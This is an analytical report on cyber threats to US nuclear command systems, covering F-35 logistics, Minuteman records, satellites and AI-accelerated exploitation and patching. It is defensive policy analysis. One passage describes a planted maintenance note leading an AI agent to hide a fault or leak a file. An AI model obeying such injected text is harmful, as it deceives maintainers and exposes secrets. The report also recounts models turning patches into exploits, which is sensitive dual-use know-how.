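Floppy disks block malicious code better than USB drives do, but not completely. Borja notes that they hold little data, leave malicious code few places to hide, and do not start programs automatically. But most malicious programs are small enough to fit on a floppy, and criminals were mailing out ransomware on them in 1989.

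Getting information out of an isolated computer is harder than getting code in. Researchers have shown that malicious code can leak data by varying the sound of a computer's cooling fans, but someone has to get the code in first and then listen from nearby. An attacker on a launch network would more likely use code that works without sending anything back.

### What Stuxnet took

Stuxnet, the worm that crossed the air gap at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, appears to have come from American and Israeli intelligence services and may have entered on an employee's USB drive. According to The Record, it made centrifuges spin so fast that they broke down, and officials blamed the failures on poor maintenance or sleeping on the job and fired scientists. It did not occur to them that malicious code could have reached an isolated plant, which gave the attackers more time.

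Accounts differ on how much time. The Record puts it at about a year, while CSIS's *Cyber-Nuclear Nexus* reports that an early version had apparently entered the plant four years before Iran identified the breach in 2010. The two figures may start from different versions of the worm.

The attack also took a great deal of preparation. CSIS puts its cost at hundreds of millions of dollars and cites that as evidence that air gaps are worth having. The attackers had to know which industrial controllers ran the centrifuges and how the plant had arranged them, because they wrote the damaging code to act only on that arrangement. They used several zero-days and signed parts of the worm with keys stolen from legitimate companies. The worm spread to computers outside Natanz, which led to its discovery.

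AI would reduce only part of that cost. It could help find the zero-days and interpret the controllers' code, but it would not reveal the layout of a secret plant, recruit somebody to carry a drive inside, or build a replica for testing. Suppose an operation costs $300 million, a third of it for software work. If AI cut the software cost by 90 percent, the operation would still cost $210 million, which a nuclear-armed state could afford but most criminals could not.

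A launch network would be a harder target than Natanz in one respect. Stuxnet could do its damage over months. Code meant to block a launch order would have to survive every inspection, repair and update until the day of the order, and the attacker might have no way to check that it was still there.

### How data reaches an F-35

Auditors have published much more about the F-35's logistics than about those of any launch system. The F-35A is also a nuclear aircraft. Two of them dropped test versions of the B61-12 bomb in the last flight exercise for the aircraft's nuclear design certification, according to a photo caption in Defense Daily's *F-35 ALIS to ODIN Transition Contract Expected Early Next Year*.

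The F-35 depends on the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), a set of more than 65 applications for maintenance, spare parts, training and mission planning. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020) describes how data moves between ALIS and the aircraft.

1. Before a flight, the pilot loads mission planning data into the jet from a removable memory device known as the "brick".
2. During the flight, the brick records mission and maintenance data.
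3. After landing, the crew transfers that data to the squadron's server. Mechanics consult and update maintenance records on rugged laptops.
4. The squadron's server exchanges data with a national server, which connects to a single central unit owned by Lockheed Martin, the jet's manufacturer. The national server also distributes software to that country's whole fleet.

A jet that flies 100 times a year therefore makes about 200 transfers by brick, even if nobody connects it directly to a network. A Lockheed Martin executive said in Defense News' *Could Connectivity Failure Ground F-35?* (2016) that the servers communicate over encrypted military links, not the public internet. An infected server could still pass on a bad file.

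### Wrong records and postponed tests

ALIS has caused problems even without being attacked. Many F-35 parts have an electronic record that shows, among other things, how much life they have left, and a jet is supposed to fly only if all its records are complete. In June 2018 one base received 263 spare parts, of which 213 had no electronic record. Another site reported up to 400 record problems in one week.

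Squadrons coped by overriding the system. People at one site told GAO that their leaders commonly let a jet fly with more than 20 missing or wrong records that ALIS treated as reasons to ground it. An attacker who falsified records to ground the fleet might therefore achieve little, because commanders are used to ignoring such warnings. But the same habit could help an attacker hide a worn part by falsifying its record, since crews would have trouble telling the false record from the other errors.

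Physical parts are poorly tracked too. *Pentagon Still Cannot Account for Billions of Dollars in F-35 Spare Parts* (D'Urso, 2026) reports a GAO finding that more than 17,000 F-35 parts, worth at least $1.3 billion, are missing from official records. Nothing suggests that anyone has tampered with them. But without a record of where a part has been, the military would find it harder to rule out tampering at a supplier or later.

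The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, has examined the system's security more directly. It planned nine cybersecurity tests of the F-35 for fiscal year 2025, but the testers completed only three, mainly because the team had lost many of its people. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* reports that the program had fixed many earlier flaws and that the tests found new ones. The aircraft available for these tests were permanently grounded and also needed for software development, so testers could not try anything too disruptive.

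### From ALIS to ODIN

The replacement for ALIS is the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN). The F-35 Joint Program Office's *Alis/Odin* describes it as a cloud-native system that lets engineers deliver updates quickly. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to handle logistics and mission planning software for F-35* (2026), ODIN's equipment fits in two cases weighing about 140 pounds together, while existing ALIS servers can weigh more than 800 pounds.

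The software has progressed more slowly. Air Force budget documents had said squadrons would begin receiving it in 2023, but Defense Daily's *Start of F-35 ODIN Software Fielding to Squadrons Delayed Until 2025* reported a delay of about two years. The program originally planned to move all the ALIS software to the new equipment in one update, but according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, it now plans to do this gradually, with a release every six months. Each release takes 18 months to develop, so engineers will usually be working on about three at once.

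The transition was still under way in 2026. A $47.6 million order announced in February covers work on both systems that is due to finish by December. GAO's auditors recorded in follow-up notes to *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020) that by April the Pentagon had set up a way to measure ODIN's performance and its effect on the fleet. They also wrote that ALIS "has been renamed" ODIN, so a squadron that reports using ODIN may still be running a good deal of ALIS software.

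Old flaws can carry over when old code is moved to a new system. DOT&E advised the program to fix the known flaws in ALIS and check the repairs before moving ALIS software to ODIN. It had given the same advice in its three previous annual reports.

### If the system failed before a nuclear mission

A failure of ALIS or ODIN could not by itself release or arm a nuclear bomb, because both are ground systems and the bombs have their own locks. Under NATO's sharing arrangement, the bombs would stay in American custody until just before an approved use, according to TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*. A failure could threaten the "always" half of the always/never rule, however, by leaving too few jets ready or making them easier to shoot down.

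GAO and military officials have disagreed about how soon that would happen. GAO warned in 2016 that a failure at one of the central servers could take the entire fleet offline. Lieutenant General Christopher Bogdan, who ran the program, said there was "absolutely" no truth to the idea that losing the connection could ground the jets. The Pentagon told GAO that the fleet could operate for up to 30 days while mechanics tracked their work offline. General Ellen Pawlikowski, who led the Air Force's procurement and maintenance command, said she could fuel, fly and repair a jet without ALIS, but would eventually have to report the parts she had used so that the supply chain could replace them.

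Bogdan's view is more convincing for a short outage and GAO's for a long one. An outage that began on the morning of a nuclear mission would probably matter little, while one that began two months earlier might leave squadrons short of parts. But as of December 2019, the Pentagon had not determined how long the jets could safely fly without ALIS. DOT&E has since observed limited tests of disconnected operations, in which testers cut the squadron's server off from the flight line in 2023 and from the national server in 2024.

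The F-35 fleet has few usable jets to spare. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that American F-35s could perform at least one of their missions only 44 percent of the time in fiscal year 2025, and all of their missions only 25 percent of the time. At those rates, a squadron of 24 would have 10 or 11 usable jets, six of them fully capable. Nuclear squadrons may do better than average if they get priority for parts.

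Bad mission data could do more harm than a logistics outage. The files that pass through ALIS and ODIN include information on enemy air defenses, which the jet uses to plot a route that is hard to detect. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security told Breaking Defense (2025) that F-35s without software updates could still fly but would be much more likely to be shot down. She was discussing what would happen if Washington cut off an ally, after rumors of a remote "kill switch" that the program office denied in Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch*. A hacker could not cut off spare parts and maintainers as completely as the American government could, but could try to falsify the files. That may be worse than losing them, because pilots would confidently fly the wrong route. Any such weakness would also concern Britain, which plans to buy F-35As for NATO's nuclear mission.

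### Bombers that change more often

Other nuclear aircraft are moving toward frequent updates. Northrop Grumman has said that its B-21 stealth bomber will gain new abilities through agile software upgrades instead of the large, widely spaced upgrades of earlier aircraft. The company and the Air Force also want to update its older stealth bomber, the B-2, faster by using newer software methods and a more open design. Public descriptions do not cover how the updates will reach either bomber or which updates will affect nuclear weapons.

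More updates mean more chances to introduce something harmful. If each update had a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying malicious code, a bomber updated every two years would have about a 1.5 percent chance of receiving malicious code over 30 years, and one updated every six months would have about a 5.8 percent chance. But frequent updates also let the Air Force repair known flaws sooner, which may well outweigh the added risk.

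Accidental faults are the more certain harm from software updates. The F-35 program planned three test versions of one recent software release and needed at least 13. During fiscal year 2025, testers filed 17 deficiency reports on it, six of them in the most serious category. Many concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions. A bomber program can limit these faults by keeping the code that handles nuclear weapons separate from the rest, so that a change to the radar software doesn't affect it.

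### One place for Minuteman's records

In July 2026 the Air Force asked companies for an AI agent to combine the records of its Minuteman III missiles. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force seeks AI tool to help manage Minuteman III ICBM sustainment* (2026), the records are spread across about 60 disconnected systems, from shared networks to local hard drives. Staff spend many hours combining them by hand to answer questions such as when a part will need replacing. The agent would bring design drawings, maintenance data and other records into a single interface in near real time. Earlier attempts to build a central system failed. The notice gives AI no role in launching or operating the missiles.

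The Air Force would gain most in maintenance, where a pattern of failures may be visible only to someone with records from every base. Spotting such patterns is especially useful for a missile that must serve longer than planned. Security could improve too, since a tool that compared design drawings with maintenance records might find more undocumented updates like those Pentagon testers found in old networks.

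The same tool would also be very useful to a spy. Suppose a spy has a 5 percent chance of getting into any one system. With 60 separate systems of equal size, the spy would on average get 5 percent of the records. With one combined system the average is the same, but the spy has a 5 percent chance of getting everything. A complete set would be far more useful than its separate pieces, because the spy could learn from it which parts wear out, which equipment is taken to which missiles, and where a forgotten connection might be. The tool would draw on the old systems but might not replace them, so the existing ways in could remain.

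The first phase covers only controlled unclassified information, which the government restricts but doesn't classify. The Air Force may later add secret data. Limiting the first phase this way helps, but records that are harmless separately can reveal something secret in combination, and the Air Force wants the agent to find such combinations. An AI agent can also mistake text in a document for an instruction, so a planted maintenance note might lead it to hide a fault or disclose a file.

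Most of these dangers are manageable if the agent receives copies of the records and cannot change the originals. Mechanics should also check its advice against the missile itself before acting on it. The worst design would let the agent write to the systems that schedule repairs or prepare software for the missiles, because the agent would connect 60 previously separate systems.

More people will need access during the same period. The main support contract for the missiles, which BAE Systems has held since 2013, ends in July 2027. Washington Technology's *Air Force charts new path to recompete nuclear missile support work* (2026) reports that the Air Force plans to hold a separate competition for the information technology work. If new companies win, their staff will need accounts and training, and someone will have to cancel the old accounts.

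### Joining nuclear and conventional networks

Maintenance connects systems for minutes or hours at a time, but the Pentagon's plans for command networks could connect some parts of NC3 permanently. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that integrating NC3 is the fourth of five lines of effort in the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for its all-service network, Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2). They add that the strategy relies on AI to sort and analyze incoming information, and that an extended version includes key allies.

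The conventional side of this network is already changing quickly. In January 2026 the Air Force sought companies to add AI to its cloud-based command software, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Air Force asks industry to integrate artificial intelligence (AI) into command-and-control software* (2026). The wider goal is to let any sensor pass information to any weapon.

Integration could mean several things, and the public strategy does not specify which. Missile-warning satellites could send their data to conventional commanders, who need it to protect troops and ships. That requires no data to flow back. A president facing Harvey's "essay test" would want information from the conventional war brought into the nuclear conference. Designers could show it on a separate screen with no connection to the equipment that sends orders. Neither kind of link would do much to improve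 the launch-order channel.

### Controls on what crosses

The military can still control what goes into an isolated system. Four common controls stop different things, and AI affects them differently.

| Control | What it stops | What can still get through | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way data link | Data going the wrong way | Malicious data going the permitted way | Nothing in the link itself, but flaws in the receiving program become easier to find |
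| Signed updates | Updates altered after signing | Malicious code signed with a genuine key | Flaws in the signing and checking software become easier to find |
| Dedicated test equipment | Infections from other networks | Infections in the equipment's own updates | Obscure equipment becomes easier to understand |
| Two-person handling | One person acting alone | Code that neither person can see | Very little |

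A one-way data link can be as simple as an optical fiber with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. No software flaw can make the receiver send light back, so AI weakens this control least. The protection depends on the link's direction. A link that carries status reports out of a launch network gives an attacker no way in, and the same arrangement would suit the Minuteman records. A link that carries data into the network protects the network's secrets but can still let in a malicious file. The sender also gets no confirmation that a message arrived, a serious drawback for launch orders.

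Filters that inspect two-way traffic between classified and unclassified networks are more flexible, but they are software and can have flaws. In fiscal year 2024, the F-35's testers were preparing to test a device for passing data between such networks.

Updates need to be signed, but a valid signature does not prove that an update is safe. The compromised SolarWinds updates and parts of Stuxnet carried valid signatures. If the signature method is sound, AI cannot simply guess the signing key, so an attacker would do better to look for flaws in the computer that holds it. Keeping that computer offline helps, as does requiring a second signature from a separate organization that has built and checked the update independently.

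Dedicated test equipment is meant to connect only to the weapon and a few approved machines, a rule that would have kept out an infection like agent.btz if people had followed it. Crews can also start each visit from a fixed, read-only copy of the equipment's software, so that an infection picked up at one missile doesn't spread to the next. But the equipment itself eventually needs an update, and the machine that supplies the update could infect it. AI also weakens whatever protection the equipment gets from being obscure.

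Work on American nuclear weapons already follows a two-person rule. A second technician can object when the first tries to use a forbidden drive or an unfamiliar part, and AI doesn't change that. But two honest technicians can follow every rule and still install an infected file that came through official channels. The two-person rule works best when combined with a technical check that neither technician can skip.

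The simplest way to protect an isolated network is to bring software and data into it less often. A network that carries only launch orders needs fewer updates, so its maintainers can spend weeks examining each one. An F-35 squadron moves data to and from its jets on every flight, so it cannot spend that long on each transfer.

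## Satellites and ground stations

A communications satellite has to be able to receive signals from distant aircraft, submarines and command posts at any moment, whereas a buried launch network can go for weeks without receiving anything from outside. Anyone in the satellite's coverage area with a suitable transmitter can send it a signal too. Technicians can't visit the satellite, so designers must leave open a radio channel for new software, which is the kind of channel an intruder would want.

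The Space Force can protect the radio link to its satellites by keeping ground computers off the internet and building satellites that ignore any command without a valid authentication tag, but these measures don't isolate the link.

### Four places to attack

| Piece | Its job | What an attacker could gain there |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Detects missile launches or relays messages | Loss of service, false sensor data, or control of that satellite |
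| Control station | Steers satellites, updates their software and processes their data | Delay, loss of service, false data or loss of control, possibly across the whole fleet |
| User terminal | Connects a command post, aircraft or submarine to the satellite | Loss of service for that user, or false data on the user's screen |
| Links | Carry signals by radio, and by cable between ground sites | Delay or loss of service; false data if authentication fails |

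The radio links are the easiest part for an attacker to reach, because jamming them requires a strong enough signal but no software flaw. The AEHF communications satellites use extremely high frequencies partly for this reason. According to Chatham House, these frequencies are harder to jam than the bands ordinary military radios use, and they are less disrupted by the radio blackout after a nuclear explosion.

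A control station is harder to reach but much more valuable to an attacker, because it can command every satellite it manages. Some terminals may be nearly as valuable. Hays and Mineiro (2024) write in *Modernizing Space-Based Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* that terminals such as the Family of Beyond Line-of-Sight Terminals give leaders the network's cryptographic keys and control functions during a nuclear war. This lets leaders run the network after an attack has destroyed the ground stations, but it also makes those terminals attractive to spies.

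### The protected communications satellites

The six AEHF satellites that the military launched between 2010 and 2020 carry many of the links for nuclear command. In July 2025 Space Systems Command awarded Boeing $2.8 billion for the first two satellites of the replacement, Evolved Strategic SATCOM (ESS), with options for two more. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Awards $2.4B Contract for New Nuclear Command and Control Satellites* (whose text, unlike its headline, gives $2.8 billion) reports that Boeing expects to deliver the first two by 2031. The Space Force plans to have an initial capability by 2032, according to the same article, and the oldest AEHF satellite will be 22 years old that year.

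The Space Force is buying the ESS satellites, ground system and encryption equipment, while each armed service buys its own terminals. Hays and Mineiro report that the current family of terminals fell more than a decade behind schedule under its original contractor, also Boeing, before Raytheon received a new contract in 2014.

Several companies are developing the ESS ground software in short cycles, under separate contracts for separate functions. This should let engineers fix flaws quickly. It also means that the software that controls the country's most protected satellites will probably change often, and that someone has to make the separately written parts work together.

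ESS will serve nuclear users, while separate satellites take over tactical communications. Fewer people will then have ESS terminals that an intruder could use as a starting point. But an enemy might be more willing to attack the tactical satellites if it no longer feared also disrupting nuclear command. Hays and Mineiro cite an analysis by Wilson and Rumbaugh, who found that the split had strategic consequences but may not have been a strategic decision.

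### Missile warning moves to many satellites

The SBIRS infrared satellites, which would give the first warning of an attack, are few and large. General Hyten called them "big, fat, juicy targets" in 2017. Until this autumn the Space Force also had two satellites left from the Defense Support Program, which dated from 1970. They took part in an exercise in early September 2026 and then moved to a graveyard orbit (Albon 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). Their retirement leaves infrared warning more dependent on one design until the successors arrive, although ground radars still provide a separate check.

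The main successor in high orbit, Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared, is late. Its managers expected the first satellite to be ready in September 2025, but a crowded launch schedule delayed its launch to at least March 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *First Next Gen OPIR missile warning launch pushed to 2026* (2025). In October 2026 Albon said the Space Force was still preparing to field its new warning architecture.

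The Pentagon is also putting many smaller, cheaper satellites in low orbit, at an expected cost of $35 billion through fiscal year 2029. The first ones with some operational use began launching in September 2025, according to GAO's *Can DOD's Ambitious New Missile Threat Tracking System Deliver*. Each satellite will need replacing after about five years. This gives engineers regular chances, which the builders of AEHF never had, to remove old flaws and improve the hardware, but also gives attackers new suppliers and programs to target every few years.

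GAO's published findings suggest that the program is moving faster than its technology is maturing. Space4Peace's *GAO flags risks in Space Development Agency's missile-tracking satellite program* quotes GAO's finding that the commercial satellite bodies and flight software needed "significant, unplanned development and upgrades". Managers had argued that the satellites were ready to build because they used commercial products. GAO had earlier criticized the agency for buying later batches before showing that the laser links between satellites worked. Although these findings concern engineering rather than security, heavily modified commercial software loses some of the benefit of having many other users, because those users never run the modified version.

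In November 2026, GAO reported that the Pentagon had no coordinated way to manage supply risks to its new satellite networks and that parts shortages had delayed one missile-warning program's first launch to May 2027, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Calls for Coordinated Management of U.S. Military Space Supply Risks* (2026).

### Software that combines the reports

These satellites rely heavily on ground software called Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE), whose cost Hays and Mineiro put at $2.4 billion. It's the open system that Raytheon compared to a smartphone. The Space Force has divided it into several efforts, including satellite control, data processing and relay stations. Frank Calvelli, a former Air Force acquisition chief, wanted ground systems delivered before the satellites they serve. Hays and Mineiro doubted that FORGE could be delivered that early. They also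 worry that rushing could leave avoidable weaknesses in a system that will be used for decades.

Warning crews have decades of experience interpreting excellent data from a few sensors, but they will now have to combine poorer data from many. If each satellite produced one false report a year, six satellites would produce six a year and a hundred would produce about two a week. Software can discard most of these by requiring several satellites to detect the same event. But an intruder in the ground software could alter the combined result after that check, and every screen would then show the same false attack.

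Hays asks how much weight such data should get. He writes that a SBIRS report alone might be enough to wake the president, and SBIRS has passed nuclear certification under classified rules. Many of the new satellites may contribute to warning without being certified, and Hays thinks the military is deploying them faster than anyone is working out how to certify them. No public test shows how well FORGE would resist an intruder. Even for SBIRS, the public record includes only the 2016 disclosure that testers had never completed a penetration test.

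### The attack on KA-SAT

The best public example of an attack on a satellite network is the hack of KA-SAT, a commercial network through which the American company Viasat sold broadband across Europe. It happened on February 24, 2022, about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine. The United States, Britain and the European Union later blamed Russia.

Viasat published its own account that March. The hackers got in through a misconfigured VPN appliance, a device that lets staff connect to a private network from elsewhere. They moved through the network to the part used to manage customers' equipment, and sent legitimate management commands to a large number of home modems at once. The commands overwrote essential data in the modems' memory, so the modems could no longer connect. Researchers at the security company SentinelOne found a program that erases this kind of memory and named it AcidRain.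 Viasat said their analysis was consistent with its own findings.

Several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe lost service. The German manufacturer Enercon lost remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines, which kept generating electricity automatically. Viasat found no sign that the hackers had damaged or taken over the satellite itself. It stabilized the network within days, but getting customers back online took much longer. The modems were repairable, but Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacements to distributors because this was quicker for many customers.

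The attack's military effect is harder to judge. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, at first described a huge loss of communications at the start of the war. He later said that the armed forces had relied mainly on landlines and used the satellite service as a backup. If his later account is right, the attack succeeded technically but achieved much less militarily, because Ukrainian forces could communicate without the satellite service.

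The hackers succeeded because the modems were centrally managed. Disabling 30,000 modems separately, at one minute each, would have taken about three weeks, but the management network let the hackers do it in a morning. They exploited a configuration mistake and used the operator's own commands. Nothing in Viasat's account suggests that they also needed a flaw in the satellite or a new vulnerability of the kind AI makes easier to find.

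### Why a military network is different

A company with tens of thousands of household customers can't send a technician to every house, so it has to manage their modems remotely. It also wants staff and contractors to be able to log in from elsewhere. Eutelsat, the previous owner of KA-SAT, was still running the satellite's residential service for Viasat through a subsidiary. Government customers that Viasat managed directly on the same satellite kept their service.

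A nuclear command post has its own technicians, guarded equipment and government encryption, so its operators can do without much of that remote access. AEHF's designers also expected a hostile state to attack it, while KA-SAT was built mainly to sell internet connections. These differences make a copy of the 2022 attack unlikely to work on AEHF.

The same kind of failure may still be possible. Any network with central control may have a command that an intruder could use to disable many terminals, and public documents don't show whether AEHF or ESS has one. Engineers could limit the damage by requiring a person at each terminal to approve software changes, or by keeping a read-only copy of the software for the crew to restore. A crew that could restore its terminal in five minutes would be far better off than a customer waiting for a new modem, but five minutes is still a long time during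 a missile attack.

The Space Force still hires Viasat for other military work. In June 2026, it gave the company a contract to build, launch and deliver a satellite for its tactical communications program (Holmes, 2026, *Viasat Secures PTS-G U.S. Space Force SSC Swarm 1 Contract*).

### Flaws inside satellites

The KA-SAT hackers did not attack the satellite itself, but researchers have since examined the software on board several others. The most systematic public study is *Space Odyssey* (2023), by Johannes Willbold, Moritz Schloegel and colleagues. They analyzed the firmware of three real satellites: ESTCube-1, a small Estonian student satellite; OPS-SAT, which the European Space Agency built for experiments; and Flying Laptop, from the University of Stuttgart. They also surveyed 19 professional satellite developers.

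The researchers found serious vulnerabilities in all three satellites, and proper protection against unauthorized commands was often missing. They blamed an outdated reliance on security through obscurity, a defense that AI has weakened further since 2023.

Three research satellites can't show how common such flaws are in military ones. Their builders had small budgets and wanted to try things out in orbit, and no hostile government had much reason to attack the satellites. An attacker would normally have to get past a military satellite's command encryption before reaching a flaw in its software. However, an intruder in the control station wouldn't have to break the encryption, because the station would encrypt the intruder's commands like any others.

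During a European Space Agency exercise in April 2023, a team from the French company Thales used ordinary access rights on the OPS-SAT satellite to get into its onboard software and add malicious code. The team then altered pictures from the satellite's camera and hid parts of the ground, while concealing the changes from the operators. The agency could have taken back control at any time, but the same sort of change on a warning satellite could hide a launch or show a false one.

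### Adding commercial and allied satellites

Using many more satellites, including ones that companies and allies own, could reduce the vulnerability that comes from relying on a few large ones. General Chance Saltzman, then head of the Space Force, asked how many satellites an enemy would have to shoot down if nuclear command ran across 400 of them. Hays and Mineiro think mixing government, commercial and allied systems has clear benefits for most military purposes, and they cite how well commercial satellites have served Ukraine. They are less sure about NC3, where they would put nuclear certification standards ahead of speed and cost.

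Allied satellites already carry some protected American traffic. In 2024 Norway launched two satellites for Arctic communications that carry equipment for the Space Force, the Norwegian military and Viasat. This gave the United States Arctic coverage sooner and more cheaply, but the American military payloads depend on satellites that another country operates and shares with a company.

Having many satellites protects a network much better against missiles than against software failures. On July 24, 2025, SpaceX's Starlink network, which has thousands of satellites, went down worldwide for about two and a half hours without being attacked. Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX vice president, blamed a failure in the internal software that runs the core network.

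According to Hays and Mineiro, a single nuclear explosion in low orbit could make parts of the Earth's radiation belts 1,000 to 10,000 times more intense and destroy most unhardened low-orbit satellites within weeks or months. They recommend hardening any satellites that support NC3. An unhardened commercial network that is a useful backup against ordinary failures might add little after such an explosion. Commercial satellites are therefore a better addition to the everyday network than to the thin line.

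Using commercial satellites for nuclear command would bring in more operators, software and suppliers, any of which could give an intruder a way in. A commercial satellite that carried launch orders would also become a more tempting target. Washington and Moscow broadly agree that interfering with nuclear command satellites is dangerous, but Hays and Mineiro see no such understanding with China. A Chinese attack on a company's satellites that was meant to cut off troops' communications could look to Washington like preparation for a nuclear strike.

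For launch orders, the security risk is manageable if the military uses the company only to carry the message. The command center would encrypt and authenticate the order before sending it, and only the crew's own equipment would open it. An intruder in the company's network could then detect, delay or block the message, but couldn't forge one. The crew would need a commercial terminal that passed the message on and had no other connection to their launch equipment.

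Commercial warning data is harder to use safely because the company's computers may have processed it before the military sees it. It could still prompt crews to look more closely at something, but it shouldn't count as the independent confirmation that American warning rules call for, since a commercial infrared satellite works on the same physical principle as a military one.

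## Whether defenders can repair flaws before attackers use them

Modern hardening depends on engineers repairing flaws before attackers can use them. Advocates of replacement expect new equipment to make this easier because engineers can update it faster than a 1970s computer, but AI has made attackers faster as well.

The **patch gap** is the time between when an attacker could first exploit a flaw and when the defender installs a repair. If both sides learn of the flaw on the same day, the gap is the time needed to write, certify and install the repair, minus the time needed to build an exploit. The table uses invented figures, in days, for a nuclear system whose repairs take 180 days to certify.

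| Case | Write | Certify | Install | Build exploit | Patch gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 30 | 180 | 30 | 60 | 180 |
| AI builds the exploit | 30 | 180 | 30 | 1 | 239 |
| AI also writes the repair | 1 | 180 | 30 | 1 | 210 |
| Certification also falls to 30 days | 1 | 30 | 30 | 1 | 60 |

In this example, AI adds 59 days to the gap by helping the attacker and removes only 29 by helping the defender. Certification takes up most of the defender's time, and faster programming does not shorten it.

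A defender who finds the flaw first and keeps it secret is much better off, because the attacker starts later. In the third case, a head start of 210 days would close the gap. Danzig called this kind of advantage perishable.

The 180 days are an assumption, because there seems to be no public figure for how long it takes to certify a software repair. The F-35 program office said in 2024 that certifying the F-35A to carry the B61-12 had taken more than ten years of work, but that covered a whole aircraft and a new bomb. Installation can be slow too, because taking a high-priority missile off its target can require 45 days' notice. The Air Force may have a faster process for emergencies, but it has not published how long that process would take.

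### From patch to exploit

A published repair also helps attackers, who can compare the program before and after the change to work out which flaw it was meant to fix. This used to be slow, specialized work. The WannaCry ransomware of 2017 struck 59 days after Microsoft released the repair that would have stopped it.

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, tested how much AI shortens that delay. An N-day is a publicly known flaw that some users have not yet repaired. For Firefox, the Anthropic researchers gave their models the code changes from 18 security repairs to the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs programs in web pages, but withheld the bug reports and the maintainers' tests.

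Claude Mythos Preview used 14 of the 18 flaws to crash the unrepaired engine, 13 of them within 40 minutes. It turned eight into working exploits, the first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes its code changes before it ships them to users, and the median gap for these flaws was 19 days.

Windows was a harder test because the researchers had only the compiled program. They gave the models the old and new versions of the Windows kernel for 21 flaws, with a list of the functions that had changed. Mythos Preview used 18 of the flaws to cause crashes within six hours. It also built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at a total cost of $15,700. The slowest exploit took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*. Microsoft's automatic update service typically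 needs seven days to offer a repair to 90 percent of an organization's enrolled machines.

The Firefox exploits worked on the engine alone, without the browser's other protections, and the Windows ones needed an account on the machine, so neither set was a complete attack. Xiao and colleagues also note that a real attacker must find targets and avoid detection. But real attackers can be just as quick. In July 2026 they began using a flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites, about 90 minutes after its maintainers released the repair, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026).

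In nuclear command systems, the risk that attackers will exploit a flaw before operators install the repair is greatest for commercial software. When Microsoft repairs Windows, a foreign intelligence service can study the change the same day and work out how to exploit the flaw within hours, while an operator who must certify the repair before installing it waits months. If the software is custom-made, the Air Force can keep the repair secret, and an attacker would have to steal the versions from before and after the repair to compare them. An air gap would help in either case.

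### Repairs written by AI

AI models can write both exploits and repairs. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a two-year contest for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. For the final in August 2025, the organizers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven teams' systems together found 54 and repaired 43. The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a repair and cost about $152 per task.

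A repair scored only if it removed the flaw and left the program working. The organizers tested each repair against the attack inputs found by all the teams, so a system could not score by blocking only the input it knew about (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026, *SoK*). The organizers also gave the systems test programs that fed data into the software. A maintainer of old military code might have to write such programs first.

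The systems did less well on flaws that nobody had planted, repairing 11 of the 18 they found. All 11 were in Java programs. They repaired none of the six in C, according to CyberScoop. C is common in military equipment and leaves programmers to manage memory themselves. Six cases are too few to establish much, and the models of late 2026 are far stronger. But even a perfect 45-minute repair would save only about 30 of the 240 days in the table's second case.

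### Finding has outrun fixing

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported that maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities Mythos Preview had found. Most of the later figures come from Anthropic's search of open-source software, carried out alongside Project Glasswing, the program that gives selected organizations access to the model. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the totals in May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) updated them in November.

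| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share of reports repaired | 6% | 12% |

The share of flaws repaired doubled in less than six months, but the backlog nearly tripled because reports arrived faster than repairs. A much larger list contained 37,966 possible flaws, most of which no outside specialist had checked, and maintainers had repaired under 2 percent of them.

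That last figure makes maintainers look slower than they are, since they cannot repair a flaw before they hear about it, and human review limits how many reports go out. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that a serious flaw takes two weeks to repair on average, and that some overloaded maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 repaired flaws while its detailed ledger listed only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent critical or high in severity, while maintainers gave only 51.3 percent those ratings. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* says the company has withheld the details needed to check its claims. These objections make the totals uncertain and suggest that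 many of the flaws are less serious than claimed, but the backlog remains, and by Garrity's count it would be larger.

Organizations that own their code have moved faster. Anthropic said in May that companies had used another of its models to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. In April, cPanel, which makes software for managing web servers, released repairs for all its supported versions about 28 hours after confirming a serious flaw.

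### Firefox's 271 flaws

Mozilla had the most success of any defender that has published its results. Firefox 150, released in April 2026, contained repairs for 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It shipped a total of 423 security repairs that month, up from 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*.

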